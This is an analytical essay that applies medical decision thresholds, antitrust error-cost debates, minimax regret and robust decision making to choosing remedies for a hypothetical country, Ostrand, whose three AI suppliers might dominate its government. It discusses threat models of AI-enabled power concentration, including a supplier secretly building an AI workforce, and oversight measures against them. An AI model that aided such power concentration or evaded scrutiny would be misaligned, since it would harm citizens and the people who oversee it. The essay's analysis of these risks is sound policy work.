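Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is the better choice. Let p be that probability. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off a sick patient is without the treatment than with it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it. Treatment is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

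p > F / (F + M)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating the sick and H is the harm of treating the healthy. The two formulas are identical when M replaces B and F replaces H.

In Ostrand, the choice might be between paying everyone who loses income and breaking up the three suppliers. The losses below are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

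| | Loss under relative decline | Loss under domination |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0 | 90 |
| Break-up | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of the wrong choice | F = 40 | M = 80 |

Payments are the right remedy for relative decline, but under domination they result in a loss of 90 because ministers stay as dependent on the suppliers as before. The break-up causes some loss even when Ostrand needs it, because it disrupts services and gives up some of the benefits of scale. F and M are regrets, meaning the loss from the chosen remedy minus the loss from the best remedy. The threshold is a 40 / 120, or one third, probability of domination, at which both remedies have an expected loss of 30.

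An adviser who has seen only a falling labour share puts the probability of domination at 27% and should choose payments. One who has seen only the unenforceable law puts it at 64% and should choose the break-up. Both choices also depend on how bad each wrong diagnosis would be.

| F | M | Break up the suppliers above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 40 | 800 | 5% |
| 400 | 80 | 83% |

If a miss costs 800, the adviser should break up the suppliers even after a steady labour share has lowered the probability of domination to 6%, as in the earlier example. If a false alarm costs 400, the adviser should stay with payments even after both warning signs have raised that probability to 72%. Two advisers who agree on all the evidence can therefore choose opposite remedies if they disagree about these costs.

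In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of a test, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. Suppose an audit that costs 2 can establish whether Ostrand's regulator can enforce the law against a supplier, and that regulators cannot do so in 70% of captive countries and 10% of answerable ones. With F at 40 and M at 80, the audit is worth ordering if the probability of domination is between 10% and 57%. An adviser who starts at 20% should order it before choosing either remedy, provided the suppliers cannot entrench themselves while it runs.

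### What the cost of a miss includes

The asymmetry argument works only if M is large, and the usual reason for setting it high is that domination could last a long time. If M is 80 for ten years of domination, it is 800 for a century when every year counts equally. But if each year counts 3% less than the one before, as in many economic calculations, a century is only about 3.7 times as bad as a decade, so M is just under 300 and the threshold is 12%.

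M also depends on whether the remedy works. Suppose domination would be permanent and the loss under payments would be 810, but a break-up would prevent domination only one time in ten. The other nine times, Ostrand would have more suppliers, but its ministers would be just as dependent on them. The expected loss from the break-up is then 730, which brings M back to 80 and the threshold back to one third. Someone who wants a break-up because permanent domination would be terrible also has to show that the break-up would prevent it.

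Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the threshold rule assumes the probability of a disease and the harm it does are separate quantities, which is not always true. For example, when a patient who has had a blood clot gets another, doctors diagnose the recurrence by finding the new clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. A doctor who uses the risk of a new clot as both the probability of disease and the measure of harm counts it twice.

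The same mistake is possible with domination. Pettit's broad definition covers many cases that may end without lasting harm, while permanent domination is rarer and much worse. An adviser goes wrong by combining the probability of the broad category with the harm of the worst case. Suppose 20% of countries are captive, but only one in ten of those would stay captive permanently without a break-up. If M is 800 for that country and 80 for the other nine, the average is 152 and the threshold is 21%, so an adviser who starts with a 20% probability of capture should slightly prefer payments. An adviser who wrongly applies 800 to all ten would use a threshold of 5% and clearly prefer a break-up.

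For cases like the blood clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues assume the patient has the disease and ask how likely the bad outcome is. The doctor should treat if that risk exceeds the ratio of the treatment's harm to the outcome's harm, divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. If permanent domination does 800 units of harm and a break-up does 40, the ratio is 5%. A break-up that halves the risk of permanent domination is then worthwhile when that risk is above 10%.

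### Easterbrook's opposite ranking

An argument long influential in American antitrust (competition) law favors erring in the other direction. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that condemning a harmless business practice is worse than excusing a harmful one. A monopolist's high prices attract rivals, who eventually compete the monopoly away. But a mistaken Supreme Court ruling binds every lower court and deters every company that might have used the practice, and market forces don't correct it. Easterbrook therefore agreed that the permanent error is the one to avoid, but he thought that error was the false alarm.

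Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, apply this ranking to companies such as Amazon and Google, and write that the Supreme Court has built it deeply into antitrust law. Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, answers that American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s and that the framework now survives mainly because firms profit from weak enforcement. That may explain the framework's popularity, but it doesn't show that the framework is wrong, because firms can also profit from a correct argument.

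The law professor Jonathan Baker gives the more direct reply in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015). He accepts comparing the two errors but disputes the facts Easterbrook's followers rely on. They cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox as companies whose dominance eroded, but that dominance generally lasted for decades. Baker also cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and many would have lasted longer without antitrust enforcement, which ended 80% of them.

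Courts do correct bad precedents. The Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one mistaken antitrust decision and ten years to overrule another. Before then, lower courts can narrow a bad ruling, and Congress can pass a law to override it. The Court's ban on minimum resale prices is a better example for Easterbrook's side. It stood from 1911 to 2007, although the Court made a large exception to it after only eight years, and people still disagree about whether the ban was a mistake.

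Baker's comparison includes only cartels that the authorities caught, and its two quickly corrected precedents leave out any bad ones still in force. But it still undermines the claim that one error fades while the other lasts. If both errors last about a decade, which is worse depends on how much harm each does per year.

That harm extends beyond the accused company. Baker imagines a penalty so severe that nobody ever parks at a fire hydrant. No court would ever convict the wrong driver, but a doctor rushing to save a life would be afraid to stop there. In Ostrand, a mistaken break-up could discourage people from investing in other companies. It could also make suppliers less law-abiding, because they have one less reason to obey the courts if they expect to be broken up either way. A miss shows every other large company that it can ignore the regulator.

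### Whether domination would correct itself

Easterbrook's correction depends on high prices that attract rivals. In captive Ostrand, the suppliers may well charge low prices, since the problem is that ministers cannot do without these suppliers. A rival could instead offer ministers independence, but the established suppliers might keep it out. Baker gives the example of Microsoft, which protected Windows by excluding new internet browsers that threatened it. An AI supplier that rents computing power to its own competitors would be even better placed to exclude them.

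Workers and officials can check a government's power by refusing to cooperate. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes also has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and content. According to 80,000 Hours, automation could remove both of these checks. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect everyone else without losing much revenue.

How much leverage workers have lost in a given country depends on how much work people still do. Even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, work outside offices becomes more valuable, so a strike by electricians or nurses would cost more than it does today. But office workers lose leverage, including the civil servants who might otherwise refuse an improper order.

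Nobody knows how long the remaining leverage will last. 80,000 Hours cites an older survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. They put the 50% date for all human occupations at 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

Some checks on the suppliers don't depend on workers. 80,000 Hours argues that power might stay distributed partly because most people who are powerful today would lose out if one small group took control. It may also be hard for any single developer to keep a large lead. But these checks mainly prevent one group from taking all the power. They are less useful to Ostrand, where three suppliers could keep one another in check for decades while nobody else has any control over them.

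Easterbrook's optimism about monopoly therefore does not apply to captive Ostrand, and it becomes less plausible as more work is automated. Domination would not necessarily be permanent, though. As long as most people still have work that others need, a miss is probably slow and difficult to correct, which would put M between 80 and 800.

### False alarms that nobody can undo

The claim that a false alarm can be undone is the weakest part of the asymmetry argument. Two companies can merge again after a needless break-up, but other consequences may last.

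Suppose the parliament of answerable Ostrand wrongly believes that the suppliers are about to take over, so it gives a ministry emergency powers to seize data centres and suspends the suppliers' right to appeal. Ostrand now has a ministry that controls the most capable AI and answers to no court, and parliament may need the ministry's cooperation to take the powers back. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power can make it easier for officials to do so. Given the record of the elected leaders whom Rau and Stokes studied, the politicians who ask most loudly for emergency powers against rich companies may be the wrong people to have them.

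This risk changes both F and M. Suppose again that permanent domination by the suppliers makes M 800, and that a break-up under emergency powers has a 10% chance of producing a permanently dominant state, which would also be a loss of 800. That adds 80 to the expected loss from the break-up, whichever diagnosis is right. F rises from 40 to 120, M falls from 800 to 720, and the threshold rises from 5% to 14%. This weakens the argument for acting early but doesn't defeat it, since the threshold would reach 50% only if the chance of creating a dominant state were nearly one in two.

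Lost growth can also be permanent. If a mistaken break-up reduces growth from 3% to 2% a year for ten years, the country ends the decade about 9% poorer than it would have been. It stays 9% poorer even if growth then returns to 3%, unless it grows faster than that for a while to catch up.

Breaking up suppliers could also weaken coordination on safety. A developer without competitors has less reason to skimp on precautions, and if few organisations have dangerous capabilities, fewer people can misuse them to make biological weapons. Splitting three suppliers into nine could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. 80,000 Hours takes this seriously but considers the overall effect unclear, because a contest to become the only developer could make everyone more reckless. Regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers without concentrating power.

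A false alarm might bring about the power grab it warns of. 80,000 Hours argues that if everyone believes everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. In Ostrand, this could happen even if neither the ministers nor the suppliers wanted control over the country at the start. The suppliers would hear ministers describe them as would-be rulers and prepare to resist a seizure of their data centres. The ministers would discover the preparations and take them as proof that the suppliers wanted to rule.

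This scramble for power is a stronger objection to alarming announcements than to precautions. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and measures that a power-seeker could hardly exploit, such as transparency rules and audits of AI systems. But a government that hides its worries about the suppliers to avoid a scramble also becomes harder to hold to account.

### Britain's "balance of harms"

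Britain has considered making its merger law take account of the harm from each kind of error. Its competition authority can block a merger after an in-depth inquiry only if the merger is more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. This standard, called the balance of probabilities, is the threshold rule with F equal to M. In March 2019 a panel chaired by the economist Jason Furman recommended a "balance of harms" test instead. Bird & Bird's *How to control the new industry* explains that the panel was worried about large digital companies buying small potential rivals. Regulators had allowed such purchases because harm seemed unlikely in each case, and the new test would also consider how large the harm could be.

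Suppose a merger has a 30% chance of eliminating a future rival worth 100 to consumers, and a 70% chance of making a product improvement worth 10. Harm is unlikely, so the merger passes on the balance of probabilities. But the expected harm is 30 and the expected benefit is 7, so it fails on the balance of harms.

The balance-of-harms test can also be more lenient than the existing standard. *The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control* (Spiegel, 2025) shows that the existing standard depends on the median outcome and the proposed one on the mean. A small chance of a very bad outcome pulls the mean below the median, and a small chance of a very good one pulls it above. A merger with a 60% chance of harming consumers by 10 and a 40% chance of benefiting them by 50 would fail the existing test and pass the proposed one. Someone who expects great benefits from a few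 very large AI companies could use the balance of harms to argue against a break-up.

The competition authority objected within eight days. Its chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, conceded that its predecessors had not fully considered important evidence about some digital mergers, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram. But Coscelli (2019), in *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations*, expected practical difficulties in applying the test in a "transparent and robust way", worried about unintended consequences, and thought the test would affect more mergers than the panel's report suggested.

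The idea survived for a time in a narrower form. In *The SMS regime*, the Digital Markets Taskforce proposed separate merger rules for the most powerful digital firms but acknowledged the risk of overenforcement. The government then suggested that a "realistic prospect" of harm should be enough to block a merger by one of these firms (Oxera, *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime in the UK*, 2021). In May 2022 it dropped that plan but kept a duty on the firms to report their larger acquisitions (LexBlog, 2022). That duty is now part of the regime. By 2025, the law firm Travers Smith described pressure on the competition authority to support the government's growth agenda.

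British merger law already had a version of Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. A 2023 paper published by the OECD describes a first stage, at which the authority needs only a realistic prospect of harm to open an in-depth inquiry, and a second, at which it must establish harm on the balance of probabilities before it can act. The government refused to lower the second threshold for the cases where a miss would do the most harm. Coscelli's worry about transparency is serious for Ostrand too, because a regulator can defend "more likely than not" in court far more easily than it can defend an M of 800 over an M of 80.

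### Counting both errors, one measure at a time

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies similar reasoning to AI regulation. In their most extreme versions, the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, and the innovation principle permits it unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that each extreme version gives one kind of loss absolute priority, and that the milder versions are compatible because under both, regulators weigh the losses from mistaken bans and from mistaken permissions.

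The asymmetry argument can lead to the extreme version of precaution. If M rises to 8,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and hardly any country could show that domination was less likely than that. The premise that domination is "not negligibly likely" then excludes no cases. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration far from certain but likely enough to be very concerning, and doesn't give a figure. Without a figure and estimates of F and M, nobody can say whether the probability is high enough to justify a particular remedy.

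In Kaivanto's model, a government should act when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the prior odds against domination multiplied by F / M. In Ostrand, those odds are 4 to 1, so with F at 40 and M at 80 the ratio must exceed 2. The unenforceable law, with a ratio of 7, is strong enough evidence, but the falling labour share, with 1.5, is not. If M is 800, the ratio only has to exceed 0.2, so a break-up may be justified even when the evidence points towards relative decline.

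When the evidence is informative and the two errors would do similar harm, Kaivanto's model has a wide middle zone in which regulators wait and monitor. The zone shrinks as the evidence becomes less reliable for distinguishing harmful from harmless cases. If people stop trusting the evidence altogether, they will decide only by how much harm they expect from each error. Those who fear domination most will demand an immediate ban, while those who fear lost innovation will want no restrictions. The disputes among experts about democratic decline suggest that Ostrand could easily get into this position.

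Kaivanto's most useful point for Ostrand is that each measure has its own F and M. When countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, some of the substitutes added to global warming. Such a side effect makes acting more harmful whether or not the original danger was real, as the emergency powers did in Ostrand. A measure with smaller side effects has a lower threshold. Suppose a right to inspect the suppliers' systems causes a loss of 3 if the alarm is false and prevents a loss of 30 if the suppliers dominate the country. Its threshold is 3 / 33, or about 9%. An adviser who puts the probability of domination at 20% should then reject the break-up, which has a threshold of one third, but grant the right to inspect.

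## Choosing a remedy when the odds are unknown

The threshold rule requires a probability of domination, and Ostrand's advisers may not have one they can defend. Decision theorists have devised rules for such cases that use no probabilities, or only a rough range of them. These rules lead to different choices, and small changes in the estimates can reverse their results.

All the losses in the table below are invented for illustration. The figures for payments and the break-up are the same as before. "Scrutiny and access" is a package that lets outsiders inspect the suppliers' systems and guarantees other organisations the use of capable AI. It does more than a right to inspect alone, but also costs more.

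| Remedy | Loss under relative decline | Loss under domination | Regret under relative decline | Regret under domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 5 | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Payments | 0 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Scrutiny and access | 8 | 45 | 8 | 35 |
| Break-up | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Payments give the smallest loss under relative decline (0), and the break-up gives the smallest loss under domination (10). A remedy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss under the same diagnosis. Leaving things alone does worse than payments under either diagnosis, so no sensible rule would choose it.

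### What three rules pick

An adviser who is willing to name a probability p of domination can compare expected losses, which are 90p for payments, 8 + 37p for scrutiny and access, and 40 − 30p for the break-up. Payments have the lowest expected loss when p is below about 15%, scrutiny and access between 15% and 48%, and the break-up above 48%. Including the middle option changes some of the earlier advice. An adviser who has seen only a falling labour share puts domination at 27%, and should now choose scrutiny and access instead of payments. One who has seen only the unenforceable law puts it at 64%, and should still choose the break-up.

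The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities. The adviser finds the worst loss each remedy could lead to and chooses the remedy whose worst loss is smallest. Here that is the break-up, whose worst loss is 40, compared with 45 for scrutiny and 90 for payments.

In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage criticised this rule as too pessimistic and suggested comparing regrets instead. Under the rule now called minimax regret, the adviser chooses the remedy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is scrutiny, with a largest regret of 35, compared with 40 for the break-up and 80 for payments.

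In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) tell this history and say there is still no consensus on which rule to use. They ask whether AI could solve the problem that makes good probabilities so hard to get, rather than using minimax regret to choose a policy towards superintelligence. If Ostrand breaks up its suppliers, for example, nobody will ever observe what payments would have done there instead. More data of the same kind cannot fill that gap, so somebody has to make an assumption about the missing outcome. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI of the current type will be better than people at making it, though they allow that some future AI might find a decision rule no human can now imagine.

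### Guessing the odds and preparing for the worst

The philosopher John Broome's advice for climate policy is to stay with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the main worry about this advice. A policy that is best on someone's best guess may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence allows. An adviser who follows Broome and whose best guess is 14% should choose payments, because their expected loss is about 0.6 lower than scrutiny's. But if the right figure is 50%, payments have an expected loss of 45 and scrutiny 26.5, so choosing payments adds 18.5 to the expected loss.

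Wald's rule doesn't require guessing the odds, but it ignores everything except each remedy's worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider a disaster that is bad whatever the planners do. Suppose Ostrand would lose 245 under domination with scrutiny and 244 with a break-up. Wald's rule picks the break-up, accepting an extra loss of 32 under relative decline to reduce the loss under domination by 1. Minimax regret avoids this mistake because it counts only the part of a loss that another remedy could have prevented. Its advantage was small in Anderson and Zachary's test with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random losses between 0 and 1, where the average loss was 0.343 under Wald's rule and 0.329 under minimax regret.

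Minimax regret also comes with a guarantee, described in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). If Ostrand chooses scrutiny, no other remedy on the list can turn out to have been better by more than 35. The same paper adds that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a machine-learning paper, gives a mathematical argument for the rule. If success and failure are far enough apart in value, and some option succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will find such an option. Wald's rule may not, because it looks only at the worst case. This argument is little help to Ostrand, because payments fail under domination and a break-up does needless damage under relative decline.

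The case for minimising regret is also open to question. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the theory of policy choice, uses regret throughout but says that its concrete meaning is not obvious. People in captive Ostrand would bear the whole loss of 45, and knowing that 10 of it was unavoidable would be little comfort to them.

Even so, Britain's National Grid uses the rule each year to decide which reinforcements to the electricity network to start, according to Anderson and Zachary. Such decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms, and a fixed procedure without probabilities protects the planners from suspicions of favouritism. Ostrand's regulator would have the same motive, since the suppliers' lawyers would certainly ask where a figure like 27% came from, though they could ask the same about the 45.

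Minimax regret does not always favour the middle course either. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied it to 100 models of the climate and the economy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. The policy it selected ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that did best on average when all the models were treated as equally likely. In these models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much could cause roughly fifteen times as much regret as emitting that amount too little.

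A rule that minimised average regret gave almost the same path until 2050. This is puzzling because minimising average regret is arithmetically equivalent to minimising average loss if both use the same weights, units and list of policies. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from how the study measured regret or which policies it compared, rather than from an aversion to regret.

### How easily the answer changes

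Suppose a new study lowers the estimated loss from a break-up under relative decline from 40 to 30. The break-up's largest regret is then 30, against 35 for scrutiny, so minimax regret switches to the break-up. Expected loss responds more gradually. The probability above which a break-up is best falls from 48% to 39%, so the advisers at 27% and 64% keep their earlier choices. Nobody could estimate the loss from a needless break-up closely enough to rule out an error of 10 in 40, and under minimax regret an error of that size may change the decision.

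The answer also depends on which remedies are available. If parliament rules out payments as too expensive, the smallest possible loss under relative decline rises from 0 to 5, and the break-up's regret there falls from 40 to 35. Scrutiny and the break-up are now tied, even though neither has changed and payments would not have been the minimax-regret choice anyway.

This lets people manipulate the rule by adding options. A ministry that wants a break-up could add a proposal to seize the suppliers outright, with a loss of 95 under relative decline and 0 under domination. The seizure would not win, because its largest regret is 95. But adding it raises scrutiny's largest regret from 35 to 45 and leaves the break-up's at 40, so the break-up wins. The suppliers could respond with a plan to run every public service themselves, claiming a gain of 90 if they are harmless and a loss of 110 if they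 are not. If that plan is added to the original options, payments win. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option in this way can nearly always secure a win for any option that is the sole best choice in at least one scenario. With three or more scenarios, comparing options two at a time can even produce a cycle in which each option beats the next.

Defenders of minimax regret can answer with one of the eight axioms from which the economist Jörg Stoye derived the rule. Under that axiom, a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option does at least as well. Both tricks therefore need a proposal that is supposed to beat everything else in one of the two cases, and an adviser can demand evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to find for the seizure, since a ministry that owned all the country's AI might dominate Ostranders in turn.

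The list of scenarios is harder to control. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Suppose someone adds a case in which domination is permanent and every loss under it is ten times as large. Scrutiny's largest regret becomes 350, and the break-up wins. Someone else then adds a case in which the ministry that carries out the break-up comes to dominate instead, at a loss of 400 that the other remedies would avoid. Scrutiny wins again. Both cases are possible, and each changes the result however unlikely it is, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

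For the same reason, minimax regret ignores the signs of contestability that Ostrand's advisers collected. It picks scrutiny whether the evidence points to a 6% or a 72% probability of domination. One way to use the evidence is to set a range for the probability and compare each remedy's highest expected loss within that range. If the advisers can agree only that domination is between 5% and 50% likely, that loss is 45 for payments, 38.5 for the break-up and 26.5 for scrutiny, so they should choose scrutiny. After they find the unenforceable law, the range is 27% to 88%. The highest expected loss is then about 40 for scrutiny and 32 for the break-up, so they should now choose the break-up. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules of this kind give too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. In Ostrand, whoever insisted on 5% or 50% at the start would have a large influence on the result.

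### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, puts less emphasis on choosing a single best plan. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test each plan in many simulated futures and record its regret in each. They then look for features shared by the futures in which a plan does badly, and use them to improve the plan or design a new one.

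Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They tried 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then focused on the five assumptions that mattered most. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people could learn about it by adopting it. A government would still have to judge whether those conditions hold, but it would know which ones to investigate.

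The same exercise helps with the least certain number in Ostrand's table, the loss of 45 from scrutiny under domination. Suppose 45 is an average of two outcomes. When inspectors report a fault and the regulator can force the supplier to correct it, the loss is 15. When the report leads nowhere, the loss is 90, the same as with payments. If the regulator succeeds 60% of the time, the average is 45. Scrutiny's largest regret is then smaller than the break-up's only if the regulator succeeds more than 53% of the time.

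Captive Ostrand's inspectors lack the expertise, so the success rate of scrutiny would start near zero, making it hardly better than payments. Knowing this is more useful to parliament than a ranking of the four remedies, because parliament could recruit engineers and give the regulator an independent source of computing power before relying on inspections. The break-up needs a similar check of whether a ministry could in practice move its pension system from one successor company to another.

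Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no account of how small the regret must be. In Ostrand, the choice of remedy depends on that threshold. If people will tolerate a regret of at most 30, no remedy passes. At 35 only scrutiny passes, and at 40 the break-up does too.

Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that the method may rely on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. If an analyst simulates nine versions of relative decline and one of domination, payments will have no regret in nine of the ten futures and will look robust, but this count treats each future as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think this problem may be solvable, but an analyst in Ostrand would at least have to report results for the two diagnoses separately.

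Mogensen and Thorstad compare settling for a "good enough" option with approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose a remedy gets one vote for each diagnosis under which its regret is 35 or less. Under relative decline, leaving alone, payments and scrutiny each get a vote. Under domination, scrutiny and the break-up do. Scrutiny wins with two votes, although it is not the best remedy under either diagnosis. The comparison makes it attractive to settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best, but it doesn't show that doing so works. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, there is hardly any evidence about which methods produce good results over the very long run.

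Lempert and colleagues have also written that their method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, and does not determine the best strategy. If the method is meant to do only this, most of these objections are no longer convincing, but Ostrand's parliament still has to choose a remedy.

### Splitting the remedy

So far Ostrand has had to choose one remedy for the whole country. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a planner who can give different treatments to different people should often do so. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large error if another is better. Dividing people between treatments means some will get the worse one, but it limits the total error, which Manski compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

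Minimax regret gives the exact proportions for mixing two remedies, A and B. B's share is its largest possible advantage over A, divided by the sum of that figure and A's largest possible advantage over B. If A is payments and B is the break-up, the break-up could be better by 80 and payments by 40, so the break-up's share is 80 / 120, or two thirds. Regret is then two thirds of 40 under relative decline and one third of 80 under domination, which is about 27 in both cases and below the 35 from scrutiny alone. A mixture of about 60% scrutiny and 40% break-up would lower the largest regret further, to about 21.

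These calculations assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. That is reasonable for many medical treatments, but much less so for a country's AI suppliers, who affect everyone at once.

Two thirds of a break-up could mean breaking up two of Ostrand's three suppliers and leaving the third intact. If the third runs the pension system and nobody else can, ministers will fear it as much as before, and it may be able to dominate the country alone. The loss under domination would then stay at 90, and the regret would be 80 instead of 27. If the alarm was false, Ostrand would still have borne two thirds of the cost of a full break-up. The third supplier might even gain power if customers of the other two moved to it during the disruption.

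If the three suppliers were instead close substitutes, a single independent alternative might be enough to free the ministries from all of them. Breaking up one supplier would then bring the whole benefit for a third of the cost, and the largest regret would be only about 13. The value of a partial break-up therefore depends on whether ministries can replace one supplier with another or each supplier controls something essential. The latter is more likely in captive Ostrand.

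Other remedies are easier to carry out in parts. Ostrand could inspect the systems behind pensions before those behind parking permits, and each inspection would have some value without the others. But an inspected supplier could move its most sensitive work to a system that nobody inspects, so the value of each inspection would depend partly on which other systems were inspected.

### Three meanings of "robust"

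Ostrand has no remedy that is robust in the sense of being the best choice under both diagnoses. Payments beat doing nothing in both cases, which is a good reason to act, but the break-up is far better than payments if the problem is domination.

More often they mean that the remedy is tolerable in both cases, even if it is best in neither. Lempert and colleagues use a similar definition, and it is the appropriate one for a robust remedy in Ostrand. Scrutiny and access qualify if people can accept a regret of 35. People have to judge how much loss they are willing to risk, because this can't be calculated.

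Advice can also be called "robust" if it would stay the same when the estimates changed. In this sense, Ostrand's minimax regret case for scrutiny over payments is more robust than its case for scrutiny over a break-up. Scrutiny has a smaller largest regret than payments unless scrutiny's loss under domination doubles, from 45 to 90. But it loses its advantage over the break-up if the break-up's loss under relative decline falls from 40 to 35. An adviser who cannot rule out domination can therefore warn parliament with some confidence against relying on payments alone, but should be much less confident that scrutiny is better than a break-up.

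## Disclosure, independent scrutiny and wider access to AI

The "scrutiny and access" package did tolerably well under both diagnoses in Ostrand's loss table. It would consist of separate measures, and the usual proposals are reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluators, technical experts for parliament and the courts, and access to the strongest AI models for people who check on the powerful. These are control remedies, so they would do little to raise the labour share. Whether Ostrand should adopt any one of them depends on how much good it does if the suppliers dominate the country, how little Ostrand would lose by it if they don't, and who gains power from it.

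### Measures against several threats

Rose Hadshar argues for prioritising measures that help against several threats at once. In her interview with Qureshi, she describes three ways AI could concentrate power. A small group could seize power deliberately, most people could lose their economic leverage as AI replaces their labour, and people could lose the ability to understand what is going on and act together. Each makes the others easier, since people without leverage are less able to resist, and confused people may not notice a threat. Hadshar thinks research in this area is too immature for a firm ranking of remedies, which is a reason to prefer measures that are useful whichever threat turns out to matter most.

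One of her candidates is disclosure of who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power. Suppose Ostrand's suppliers had to report this every three months. If a supplier were secretly assembling a huge AI workforce, the reports would show a jump in computing power that no customer accounted for. They would also show that the interior ministry had bought enough capacity to read everyone's messages, and the tax office could see from them how much business each supplier does.

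Hadshar also favours AI tools that help people make sense of events. She expects change to become too fast for anyone to follow without AI to filter the news. She considers groups such as journalists and judges a more important check than the public as a whole. If voters understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a majority for a policy that harmed most of them, but better information would not stop a leader who no longer needed a majority.

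All three of Hadshar's threats can end in domination, so a measure that helps against all of them may still be a waste if Ostrand is only in relative decline. Its cost in that case is a separate question.

### Reporting duties

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funder's list of work it would support, describes what an observer of power would want to know about, including secret agreements between governments and AI developers, the use of AI in critical government functions, and changes in the developers' internal policies. Existing American laws mostly cover other things. California, for example, sets requirements for AI companies' safety frameworks, but a company could fully comply without revealing how much a government agency depends on it.

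In answerable Ostrand, a reporting duty would help a little. The tax office could compare declared profits with reported business, and advisers would learn earlier if ministries were becoming dependent on a supplier. In captive Ostrand, the suppliers could report whatever they liked, as they already do with their tax figures. The duty works better if someone else keeps a record of the same activity. If a supplier reports that its data centres used 100 units of electricity but the grid operator recorded delivering 150, inspectors can question the difference even if they understand nothing about AI.

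The paperwork would be a small burden for three large suppliers, but a duty that also covered small firms would burden those firms most and could protect the suppliers from new competitors. A detailed register would also show the government which AI tools a newspaper or an opposition party relies on. Parliament could reduce this danger by exempting small users and publishing only totals for private customers.

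Longview suggests that when the government uses AI, officials should have to keep chat logs and records of what AI agents did, and judges should control access to them. That would strengthen courts and parliament against ministers, whereas a register that only ministers could read would strengthen ministers.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would forbid AI companies from punishing employees who do so. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compare the bill with best practice elsewhere. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress.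 They would need only a reasonable belief that they had found a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

Protecting people who report danger matters because few federal laws apply to AI. Most existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* explains. An engineer who sees a model do something dangerous in testing may therefore have no violation to report and no clear protection.

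An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal district court. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An unfriendly department could therefore stall a case for only about six months, but it could also rush out a badly reasoned decision on day 179. Asterisk concedes this weakness but argues that the administration would at least have to put its position on the record.

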